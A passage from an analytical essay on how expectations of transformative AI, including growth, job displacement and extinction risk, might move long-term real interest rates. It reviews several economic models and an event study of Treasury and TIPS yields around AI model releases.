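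Default risk also complicates the oldest data. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay. Chow and colleagues suspect that much of the centuries-long decline in his series reflects governments becoming more reliable borrowers, and that people may also have become more patient. If so, these changes could have outweighed the upward pressure on rates from growth, which rose from almost nothing to about 2% a year.

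These objections explain a weak link better than a negative one, since random errors in estimates of expected inflation would weaken a true relationship without reversing it. They also don't rule out the simpler possibility that the last few decades were unusual. This could be tested by applying the backward-looking method to the countries and years that Chow and colleagues used. The difference in results would probably be due to measurement if the link they found disappeared, and to the period if it remained.

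For someone buying TIPS today, evidence from recent decades is probably more relevant than older evidence, because both TIPS and the current monetary system are recent. But the recent data cover only thirty years, during which growth and real rates both drifted down in many countries, so they don't justify much confidence.

### Saving under the threat of death

Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how real interest rates respond to existential risk, so they turned to studies of people whose own life expectancy had changed.

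Two of the studies come from Malawi. In one, a new AIDS therapy reached some areas before others, and people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In the other, an experiment, researchers gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival, who then invested more in farming and livestock. A third study followed people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

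The 2023 paper also reports that Americans who expect to die sooner save a smaller share of their income, even after allowing for their attitude to risk, cognitive ability and social background. It adds that when deaths in childbirth fell suddenly in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%.

This is decent evidence that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But much of it concerns schooling, which is a poor proxy for bonds because a degree's payoff depends on the graduate's own working life, whereas a bond can be sold or left to someone else. One person's shorter life also doesn't move the national interest rate, because everyone else can still lend.

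The studies may understate how much the risk of extinction would reduce saving. A parent who expects to die in ten years still has a reason to save for their children, but not if the children would die too. The studies could also overstate the effect, because the patients in them had a diagnosis or a visible epidemic to respond to. An investor has only an argument that AI might cause extinction, and may not act on it.

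Nuclear war is a closer parallel, because it threatens everyone at once. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues mention studies in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but in their paper they describe some of the same research as finding that fear of nuclear war went with higher saving. The forum post appears to be right, at least about a survey of only 431 Americans by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, whose 1993 article is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s also suggested that national saving was lower where people were more afraid of nuclear war.

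Even the corrected finding is hard to apply to extinction risk. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so fear of war gives people reasons to save more as well as less. Extinction gives them no reason to save more, but nobody has observed a bond market in which investors took it seriously. The claim that extinction risk raises real rates therefore depends mostly on theory.

### What else moves long real rates

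Real rates fell around the world from the 1980s until the pandemic. Maurice Obstfeld, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, names four main causes: ageing populations, slower productivity growth, the market power of large companies, and demand for safe assets that outgrew the supply. Only slower productivity growth fits the consumption-smoothing argument directly. Christensen and Rudebusch add the falling price of machinery and other capital goods, which let firms borrow less to invest, and heavy precautionary saving in emerging economies.

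Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub tried to weigh such causes in *The race between asset supply and asset demand*, which they presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole conference in August 2025. They treat the long-run real rate as the price that balances the wealth people want to hold against the stock of available assets, which consists of government debt, physical capital and the market value of company profits. If people want to hold more wealth than there are assets, they bid up asset prices, and returns fall until the two quantities match.

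Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, reports estimates for the US between 1950 and 2024. Ageing, rising inequality and slower growth raised the demand for assets by 415% of GDP, while the supply rose by only 31%. Ageing raises demand because older people have built up savings and expect long retirements, and inequality raises it because the rich save more of their income. Both push interest rates down. Public debt pushes them up, because a government that borrows more must offer a better return to attract buyers for its bonds.

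Auclert and colleagues attribute 1.18 percentage points of the total fall in the real rate to slower productivity growth since the 1950s. If AI only restored the growth that America has lost, rates would rise by about the same amount. Silicon Continent explains that faster growth makes young workers richer compared with retirees, and the young save less. Future profits and spending on data centres would also add to the supply of assets. This supports the AI argument's prediction that rates would rise, but through differences between generations rather than a single household smoothing its own consumption. However, the estimate comes from a model of how people save, so it can't independently test that model.

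The long decline in real rates has partly reversed since 2020, and the cause is not well understood. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of r*, the underlying short-term real rate, have risen by about one percentage point. News about government deficits accounts for only about a fifth of the rise in their estimates, and the days around major AI releases account for none of it. They suggest three possible global causes: less foreign saving flowing into Western assets as trade and finance fragment, higher compensation for inflation risk after the post-pandemic surge in inflation, and investment in low-carbon energy.

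They also looked at whether investors learn about long-run rates from the Federal Reserve. Sebastian Hillenbrand had found that nearly all of the pre-pandemic decline in long-term yields took place within three-day windows around the Fed's policy meetings. One interpretation is that investors wait for these meetings to revise their view of the long run. The pattern broke down after 2020, when yields tended to fall around the meetings but rose overall. For a bet on AI, this means that long real rates can move by a percentage point for reasons that specialists still can't identify several years later.

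### From growth of a few percent to 30%

Nothing in the historical data resembles growth of 30% a year, and the regressions exclude some of the larger changes that did occur. To keep out noisy observations from crises, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or real rates by more than three. A jump in growth from 2% to 30% would be more than fifty times the largest growth change they kept. They report that when they put the dropped cases back, the signs stay the same and most of the estimates remain significant.

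If the relationship were linear, estimates of $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 would mean that a guaranteed jump to 30% growth raises real rates by 6 to 28 percentage points. Chow and colleagues doubt that assuming linearity is reasonable for so large a change, which is one reason they also built a model.

The range of estimates for $\gamma$ matters less when the arrival of AI is uncertain. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of AI, the thirty-year yield rose by 0.74 percentage points. It would still rise by 0.70 points if $\gamma$ were 0.53, the average estimate, and by 0.48 points if $\gamma$ were 0.2. Even at 0.2, the bond would be worth only a third as much in the AI case as in the ordinary one.

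The cross-country estimates may also understate how much a worldwide boom would raise real rates, because the world as a whole can't borrow from abroad. As Silicon Continent notes, real rates move together when capital can cross borders. A small country that expects to grow faster can borrow abroad without paying much more, so its growth forecast will have little effect on its own real rate.

Chow and colleagues argue that growth as fast as 30% would outweigh ageing and every other influence on real rates. Their argument is convincing if investors are nearly certain that such growth is coming. If investors see only a 20% chance of it, the thirty-year yield rises by less than the unexplained rise in r* since 2020.

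A more serious limitation is that past growth in these data mostly raised savers' incomes. If AI produced growth by replacing workers, many savers might expect to become poorer while the economy boomed, which would give them reason to save more. A regression on past growth can't show how they would behave, even if it estimates $\beta$ precisely.

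## Could transformative AI lower real interest rates instead?

People who expect AI to take over their jobs have reason to save more, even if the economy grows quickly. In some economic models based on this and related ideas, AI lowers real interest rates. If those models are right, a long bond could gain value as transformative AI came nearer, and someone who bought it to bet on slow AI would in fact be betting on fast AI.

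Most of these models still assume that people smooth consumption over time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) predicted higher real rates because people who expect to be rich or dead in thirty years place little value on a payment then. By the same reasoning, people who expect to be poor would value that payment highly, which would push rates down. The effect on rates therefore depends heavily on who holds the bonds and how AI affects those people.

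### Bondholders who miss the boom

Caleb Maresca predicted higher interest rates in a 2025 paper on the race for wealth, but reached the opposite result in 2026 in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the newer paper's baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

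In the mechanism Andrews and Farboodi describe, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. Households that own safe bonds but few shares miss these gains, and their wages may fall too. If those households set the price of safe bonds, the risk-free rate depends on their consumption, which can drop even while total consumption grows rapidly.

In the earlier example, AI may arrive in year ten, impatience is 1%, $\gamma$ is 1 and ordinary growth is 2%. If AI halves what bondholders would otherwise consume in year thirty, instead of making them rich, an extra unit of consumption that year is worth twice as much to them as it would be without AI.

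| Chance of AI | Thirty-year yield if bondholders become rich | Thirty-year yield if their consumption halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

With a 20% chance of AI, shared abundance lowers the bond's price by about 20%, and halved consumption raises it by 20%. The effects are equal only because $\gamma$ is 1. Abundance can at most make the bond worthless in the AI case, but its value to people who end up poor has no upper limit. With $\gamma = 3$, halving their consumption makes the bond's payment eight times as valuable to them.

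One objection is that the AI's owners can trade bonds too. If they expect to be far richer in ten years, they should want to borrow at a rate near zero and spend the money now, which would push the rate up. Chow and colleagues relied on this when they argued that a small elite's reluctance to save would dominate bond prices. The rate can stay near zero only if something limits how much the owners can borrow, or if their own fortunes are so risky that they also want safe bonds. An equity premium above 20% suggests that risk is important in Maresca's model.

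In the model, bond yields fall only slightly at all maturities, even if businesses adopt AI very fast. Maresca therefore advises caution in using long-term yields to judge whether markets expect transformative AI. His result also implies that neither the owner nor a short seller of a long bond would earn much from being right about AI.

Maresca's two results can both hold because savers face different choices in each model. In the 2025 model, saving gives households a stake in AI, so they will lend only at a high rate. Once AI arrives, growth jumps to 30% and interest rates settle at about 35%, roughly what the standard formula implies. In the 2026 model, bondholders miss the gains. If ordinary savers think they can buy into AI, they will sell bonds to do so and rates will rise, but if they think the gains are out of reach, they will keep their bonds and rates can fall.

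### Rich households that save more

Interest rates could fall even if AI makes nobody poorer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which data centres take over tasks that workers used to do, and the income from those tasks goes to the capitalists who own the data centres. Wages rise too, because firms also install more conventional equipment for their workers, but workers' share of total income falls. Workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists save a larger share as they get richer because they value wealth for its own sake.

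Caballero gives capitalists a satisfaction of $\ln c + \theta W$ at each moment, where $c$ is their consumption, $W$ is their wealth and $\theta$ is how much they care about wealth. The interest rate at which they are content with their plans is

$$r = \rho - \theta c + \frac{\dot c}{c},$$

where $\dot c/c$ is the growth rate of their consumption. The middle term is the only difference from the standard formula with $\gamma = 1$ and no risk. Once the economy has settled down, consumption stops growing and capitalists live off the return on their wealth, so $c = rW$. Substituting this gives

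$$r = \frac{\rho}{1 + \theta W}.$$

If impatience is 4% and $\theta$ is zero, the rate is 4% at any level of wealth. With the same impatience, the rate is 2% when $\theta W$ is 1 and 1% when $\theta W$ rises to 3. The rate therefore falls as wealth grows only if the rich have a stronger urge to save. There is decent evidence that they do. Andrews and Farboodi cite several studies which find that wealthy households consume a smaller share of their income or wealth.

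But the low rate comes only after the boom. In Caballero's model, the economy can settle in a state with little AI capital or in one with a lot, and rational investors who start in the low-capital state will stay there. To reach the high-capital state, investors have to overestimate the returns on AI for a while, which sets off a wave of investment that raises interest rates. When the returns disappoint, share prices fall, but the data centres remain. If investors have built enough of them by then, the economy settles in the high-capital state with a lower interest rate. Otherwise, it returns to the low-capital state.

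A thirty-year bond covers both phases. Suppose investors had expected a real rate of 2% throughout, and now expect 4% during a ten-year boom and 1% for the twenty years after it. The thirty-year yield is still 2% because the two changes cancel out, while a ten-year bond loses about 18% of its price. These numbers are illustrative, since Caballero does not calibrate his model. An investor who bought thirty-year bonds because of this model would need a short boom or a large later drop in rates to profit.

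The high-capital state is also a larger economy, but it does not keep growing fast. While consumption grows at 30% a year, the last term in Caballero's formula adds 30 percentage points to the rate. His model is therefore a better guide to interest rates after a transformation than during one.

In a *Deccan Herald* column, the economist Tyler Cowen expects investment to outpace saving, at least in the short run. He thinks artificial general intelligence could raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more, while ageing societies are spending down their wealth. This fits the boom phase of Caballero's model, and the disagreement is mostly about how long that phase would last.

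In Caballero's model, capitalists can buy only one asset, a claim on capital, so all returns fall together. Andrews and Farboodi extend the idea to Treasuries by suggesting that investors who get richer from AI would also want more safe assets. That seems plausible, but those investors could put their extra savings into AI shares instead, and then Treasury yields would fall less.

### Disasters in which bonds still pay

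Uncertainty about income can lower interest rates even if nobody expects to be poorer on average. *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (2019) shows formally that when future incomes become riskier, people save more and the equilibrium interest rate falls. PIMCO, a large bond investment firm, applies the idea to AI and expects households at risk of job loss to save more, particularly in safe assets.

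PIMCO contrasts this with the late 1990s, when new technology made workers more productive and raised incomes widely. Based on current share prices, it thinks a narrower group will benefit this time. Share prices are weak evidence for that, since they reflect the profits investors expect and give little information about who will lose work. But the contrast explains why economists who remember the 1990s might expect rates to rise, while workers who fear replacement might save more.

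The effect is larger if people fear a disaster. Andrews and Farboodi, citing Robert Barro's 2006 work on rare disasters, note that a bond is especially valuable if it still pays after consumption has collapsed. The risk of such a disaster therefore lowers the risk-free rate, unlike the risk of extinction, which raises it.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) combines the two risks. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models a sudden jump in AI productivity that could happen in any year. In the main case, total output rises by 50% but the typical investor's share of it halves, so that investor consumes 25% less. Some of these jumps cause extinction instead. Investors can't fully insure themselves by buying shares in AI companies, because founders and early backers hold much of the equity and some of the winning firms don't exist yet.

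AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from Chen's specification, and he warns in the preface that one of its propositions is wrong as stated. He uses the model to price shares. But the investor's basic pricing condition is standard, and it also implies a safe real rate:

$$\frac{1}{1+r} = 0.96 \times 1.02^{-4} \times \Big[1 - p + p\,(1-\xi)\,f^{-4}\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the yearly chance of a jump, $\xi$ is the chance that a jump causes extinction, and $f$ is the investor's consumption after a jump as a fraction of what it would have been without one. The fours come from Chen setting $\gamma$ to 4. The table gives the rates calculated from his parameters.

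| Case | Yearly chance of a jump | Chance that a jump causes extinction | Investor's consumption after a jump | Safe real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI risk | 0% | | | 12.8% |
| Output rises by half | 1% | 0% | −25% | 10.4% |
| The same, with extinction risk | 1% | 20% | −25% | 11.1% |
| Output rises tenfold | 0.5% | 5% | −50% | 5.3% |
| The same, with a 30% tax on AI owners | 0.5% | 5% | 3.5 times as high | 13.3% |

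The starting rate of 12.8% is far too high, a common problem with simple models that use a large $\gamma$, so only the differences between rows are very useful. A 1% yearly chance of losing a quarter of one's consumption lowers the rate by 2.4 percentage points. Because the chance is the same every year, yields fall by that much at every maturity, which would nearly double the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond.

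Extinction risk weakens the effect, but in this case AI would raise the rate only if more than 68% of the jumps ended in extinction. In the tenfold case, the economy grows much more, but the rate falls much further because the investor loses half their consumption.

Taxes can reverse the result. In the last row, the government taxes AI owners' consumption at 30% and wastes 27% of what it collects. The investor still ends up with 3.5 times their previous consumption, because output has risen tenfold. The bond is then almost worthless after a jump, and the real rate is higher than it would be without AI risk. So whether an extreme boom raises or lowers real rates in this model depends largely on whether investors expect governments to share the gains.

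Households that fear losing their jobs could buy AI shares instead of bonds. In Chen's main case, with a 1% yearly chance of a jump and no extinction, investors pay 26.5 times dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares, because AI companies pay out more after a jump. A bond is good insurance only if the government still honours it after a disaster and inflation does not destroy its value.

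### Safer public finances

Treasury yields could fall because AI makes the US government a safer borrower, even if the rate on a perfectly safe loan rises. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron make this argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post. Government debt is backed by future primary surpluses, which are tax revenue minus non-interest spending. If AI speeds up growth, tax revenue rises faster than spending and the surpluses improve.

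The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Revenue responds more to growth because higher incomes push taxpayers into higher brackets, while Medicare spending depends mainly on how many people are old. Social Security pensions follow prices rather than wages once someone starts drawing them.

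According to Lustig, Kung and Paron, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of its current value. An extra half a point would raise it by $6.5 trillion and leave debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. They estimate that the 0.1-point increase would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in, but they also give an estimate of 101 basis points for the same scenario.

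This argument accepts the usual link between growth and interest rates. Lustig and his colleagues assume that in the long run real rates rise by as much as productivity growth. That assumption halves what would otherwise be a $2.5 trillion gain from the smaller change. They still expect nominal Treasury yields to fall, because other parts of the yield would fall by more than real rates rise.

Holders of TIPS would benefit less than holders of ordinary bonds. In the 101-basis-point version, 39 basis points come from lower expected inflation, which doesn't raise the value of a bond that already adjusts for inflation. Another 44 come from a smaller term premium. Most of the rest reflects a higher convenience yield, the return investors give up to hold an asset that is safe and easy to sell.

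The channel also can't grow in proportion to AI's effect on the economy. Two common models put the ten-year term premium at about 0.7 percentage points in spring 2026. Removing all of it would roughly offset the rise in yields from a 20% chance of shared abundance in the earlier example, but less than a third of the rise from a 50% chance. The argument works best for AI that adds a few tenths of a percentage point to growth, which is far too little to count as transformative.

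The fiscal argument also assumes that the government keeps the windfall. Lustig and his colleagues point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. PIMCO, which finds the argument plausible, acknowledges that it leaves out higher spending on transfers. If the government compensated workers who lost their jobs to AI, it would spend part of the windfall, and those workers would have less reason to save. Generous transfers would weaken both the fiscal and precautionary channels, so the two channels are not independent reasons to expect low yields.

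### Goods that do not exist yet

Someone who becomes much richer might still value extra money highly if there were new things to spend it on. A person with plenty of food and clothing gets little from more of either, but would pay a lot for a treatment that added ten healthy years to their life.

A small change to the standard model shows what this does to interest rates. Suppose there are $n$ kinds of goods and people divide their consumption $c$ evenly among them. An extra unit of consumption is then worth $(c/n)^{-\gamma}$, which depends on how much people have of each good. If consumption grows at rate $g$ and the number of goods grows at rate $m$, then with no uncertainty

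$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma\,(g - m).$$

If the variety of goods grows as fast as consumption, growth has no effect on the real interest rate. With impatience of 1% and no extinction risk, the rate would be 1% even if the economy grew by 30% a year. If variety grows faster than consumption, the rate drops below 1%.

Nicholas Decker, quoted on Marginal Revolution in January 2025, argued that interest rates could fall if goods improve while their prices stay the same. A dollar would then buy more satisfaction in the future, so people should save more. He used the example of televisions, which have become both cheaper and much better.

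Better quality does not always lower interest rates. If a dollar buys $q$ times as much enjoyment, an extra dollar is worth $q^{1-\gamma}c^{-\gamma}$. Each dollar buys more, but people already have more, so they need it less. When $\gamma$ is 1, the two effects cancel. When $\gamma$ is above 1, better quality makes an extra dollar less valuable, which raises interest rates. Decker's conclusion therefore requires $\gamma$ below 1, or improvements so large that they amount to new goods.

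TIPS payouts also depend on how statisticians measure prices. If a television improves while its price stays the same, and statisticians record this as a price cut, measured inflation is lower and TIPS pay out fewer dollars. With perfect measurement, improvements in quality would count as ordinary growth, and the real yield would rise as the standard formula predicts.

Judging by history, new goods do not usually cancel out the effect of growth on real rates. Mobile phones and the internet arrived during the decades covered by Chow and colleagues' regressions, yet real rates still tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. AI could be different if it produced cures and experiences that people now can't buy at any price, but those would have to appear about as fast as output grew.

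According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues concede the point about new goods in an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper, citing Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024). The appendix describes two other kinds of model in which expected AI growth could leave real yields unchanged or lower. In the first, described earlier, people care about how much they consume compared with everyone else. In the second, consumers do not plan for the distant future, so they have no reason to save less before a boom.

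Myopia is the biggest problem for the argument. Extinction risk still raises rates in the other two cases, but investors who ignore a coming boom would probably ignore a coming extinction too. Even so, myopia keeps rates flat only if it affects the investors who set bond prices.

### When each sign holds

The models in which AI makes bondholders poorer reduce to a simple comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that transformative AI arrives well before a long bond repays. In a share $q$ of the futures with AI, bondholders survive with a fraction $f$ of the consumption they would otherwise have had. In all the others they are either immensely rich or dead, and the bond is worth almost nothing to them. The prospect of AI then multiplies the bond's price by

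$$1 - p + p\,q\,f^{-\gamma}.$$

The price rises and the yield falls if $q$ is greater than $f^{\gamma}$. The table gives this threshold. For AI to lower real rates, bondholders have to end up poorer in more than that share of AI futures.

| Bondholders' loss of consumption | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

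The probability of transformative AI affects how far yields move, but not whether they rise or fall. The growth rate doesn't affect the direction either, provided growth is fast enough to make the bond nearly worthless to people who share in it. The direction does depend on $\gamma$, which mattered little when every AI future brought either abundance or extinction. With $\gamma = 1$, the value in Chow and colleagues' main calibration, AI lowers rates only if bondholders lose heavily in at least half of the AI futures. With Chen's value of 4, losing a quarter of their consumption in a third of those futures is enough to lower rates.

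Real rates should therefore rise if investors mostly expect extinction, or abundance that bondholders share through their investments or taxes and transfers. They should fall if investors give enough weight to futures in which bondholders survive but lose income to AI and receive little compensation. New goods make a fall more likely, because people who share in the abundance would still value the bond's payment. Safer public finances can lower Treasury yields in either case, but probably by less than a percentage point. If Caballero is right that saving rises with wealth, any decline should appear in forward rates for the years after the investment boom.

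The future that investors expect can change as AI improves. They might see clearly that AI will replace workers but not know until years later whether governments will redistribute the gains. Real yields could fall at first, then rise sharply once redistribution looked likely, so a short seller of bonds who was right about transformative AI could lose a lot of money before making any.

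## What have bond yields done when new AI models were released?

If a new AI model changes what investors expect of AI, bond yields should move around the time of its release. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Long-term yields tended to fall, mostly around the releases that led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. The consumption-smoothing argument predicts that yields would rise. But the sample is small, and the evidence is weaker than the best p-values suggest.

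### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 31 flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies' models were most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day, so there are 30 release dates.

Andrews and Farboodi tracked Treasury and TIPS yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also over a shorter window of 15 trading days each way. Average Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release.

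A fall of ten basis points in yield raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, correctly reports that yields fell but wrongly says that bond prices fell too.

The windows overlap a lot. Sixteen of the thirty dates are in 2025, and seven of the thirty came a week or less after the one before. A simple average would count the same weeks several times, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression, a method they took from a paper by the economist Daniel Björkegren:

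$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-b}^{b}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\} + \varepsilon_t.$$

$\Delta y_t$ is the change in a yield on day $t$, $\tau$ runs over the release dates, and $b$ is 15 or 30. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the typical one-day change $j$ days after a release, with negative $j$ for days before it. If a day is three days after one release and ten days before another, the regression models that day's change as $\alpha_3 + \alpha_{-10}$ plus noise. The coefficients sum to the total change over the window.

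The correction for overlap works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. GPT-4 and Grok 4.1 probably didn't matter equally to investors, so the coefficients blend different responses. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this, but think an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Could the fall be luck?

Long yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so they will show some average change around any thirty dates. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to judge whether the average change around AI model releases was unusually large.

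The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and runs the regression again. It repeats this 5,000 times to measure how often random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that a release is equally likely on any trading day within a given year.

That assumption fails if a company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test avoids this problem. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that the releases line up with the wrong yields. If the true alignment gives a larger fall than nearly all the shifted ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves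 out the eight most recent release dates.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with AI forecasts moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with AI forecasts moving later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The numbers are p-values, the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases have no effect on yields and the test's assumptions hold. Andrews and Farboodi corrected them for testing many maturities of Treasuries and TIPS at once. For all 30 releases together, only the permutation test with the short window gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the use of two windows doubles that p-value to 0.078.

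The evidence looks stronger for individual maturities. With the short window, the permutation p-value is below 0.005 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.01 for ten-year TIPS. The TIPS result matters more here because the argument about AI concerns real rates. One-year Treasury yields show no significant change in either window, as one would expect if investors were revising their views of the distant future.

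The longer, 15-day window gives weaker results partly because the extra days add noise. Andrews and Farboodi still preferred it for most of the 2026 paper. It was already their main window in 2025, so they did not pick it after seeing the new results.

### Releases that brought forecasts forward

A new model can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. They looked at forecasts of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The median date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

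Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases. Around the other 13, they fell only slightly, and the change was far from significant. If investors agreed with the forecasters, long bonds gained value when AI seemed to be getting closer, so they did not behave like a bet on slow AI progress.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. A third test addresses this more directly by ranking the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. The two rankings are fairly closely correlated in the short window, at 0.59 for twenty-year Treasuries and 0.58 for twenty-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the long window, the correlation is not significant, with a p-value of 0.441.

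The ranking test doesn't account for overlapping windows, so 0.003 is probably too low. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day after xAI released Grok 4.1. The windows for these two releases differ by only one day at each end, so their yield changes and forecast changes are nearly identical, but the test counts them as separate evidence.

Yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. The average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news ones. This is weak support, because the forecast had already passed 95% by autumn 2023 and hardly moved afterwards, so nearly all of the difference comes from the first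 few releases.

### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi also calculated how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the fall. They used a model close to the consumption-smoothing formula. Leaving out terms unrelated to AI, it gives the average forward rate between year ten and a later year $h$ as roughly

$$f_{10,h} \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2\,(h-10),$$

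where $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is the expected long-run effect of AI on growth, and $\sigma$ is investors' uncertainty about that effect. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome is $\delta$, and it covers both extinction and an economy so rich that savings no longer matter.

A change in $\delta$ or $g$ moves all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in $\sigma$ tilts them, because someone unsure about a permanent growth rate is less sure of consumption further ahead. The researchers used TIPS yields for years ten to twenty and found a downward shift of 0.098 percentage points per release, with almost no tilt. Greater uncertainty about growth therefore does not seem to explain the fall, at least in this model.

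If the whole shift in yields came from changes in expected growth, and $\gamma$ is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If it came entirely from changes in the probability of extreme outcomes, the average release lowered that yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total drop would be 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of extreme outcomes.

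Both totals are hard to believe. Expected growth of 2% a year would have fallen to about 0.5%. The annual chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 percentage points only if it started at least that high, which implies a chance of at least about 59% over thirty years. News between releases could have offset these changes, but its effect would have had to be similarly large. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, including the assumption that people can insure themselves against every risk.

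They also found evidence against the idea that only the chance of extreme outcomes changed. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If extinction became less likely and nothing else changed, both prices would rise by the same percentage. But ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, and the difference was marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. Expected inflation may therefore have fallen too.

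### Testing the rival explanations

Yields could also fall on good news about AI if AI made bondholders poorer, made rich savers richer or made the government a safer borrower. The safer-borrower explanation is the easiest to test. Kung, Paron and Lustig proposed it in reply to the 2025 version of the study, arguing that lower yields around releases don't necessarily mean lower growth expectations.

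If investors had come to see a US default as less likely, credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default, should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that five-year Treasury yields fell while the price of five-year swaps hardly departed from its usual path, apart from some movement early in the window. If the government alone had become safer, corporate bond yields should also have fallen less than Treasury yields, but the gap between them did not widen around the 17 releases, though it did around the other 13.

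These checks count against a change in default risk. Better public finances could still lower yields by reducing expected inflation or the term premium, which default swaps do not measure. The corporate comparison is also hard to interpret, because news about AI can make companies look safer or riskier.

Share prices provide a rough test of the idea that AI news makes investors richer and so raises their demand for bonds. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, moved much differently from usual except early in the window. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although Nvidia's price is so volatile that a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

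Andrews and Farboodi did not directly test whether bondholders expect to become poorer. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the results would be consistent with fear of worker displacement and greater inequality, or with gains going mainly to entrepreneurs, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either explanation. Good news about AI could also raise yields by making firms borrow more, but other effects clearly outweighed this one around these dates.

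### Other news and other dates

Other events around the release dates might also have moved yields. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, and bank failures tend to send investors into Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis leaving out each date in turn, and then every possible set of two or three. For the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, dropping any single date made little difference. Dropping two or three never reversed the fall in yields, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

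They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall remained significant at longer maturities. It also remained significant when they compared the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences instead of random days. When they split the sample by calendar year, yields fell in all three periods for the 17 releases, but the direction varied between periods for the other 13.

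The main finding has also held through several changes to the list of dates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first reported it from 15 dates in 2023 and 2024. That version covered five labs, the fifth being DeepSeek of China, and left out 2025 because of that year's tariff announcements and other policy changes. It used simple averages and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 for Treasuries of five years and longer. None of the results was significant when the window was only five trading days on each side of a release.

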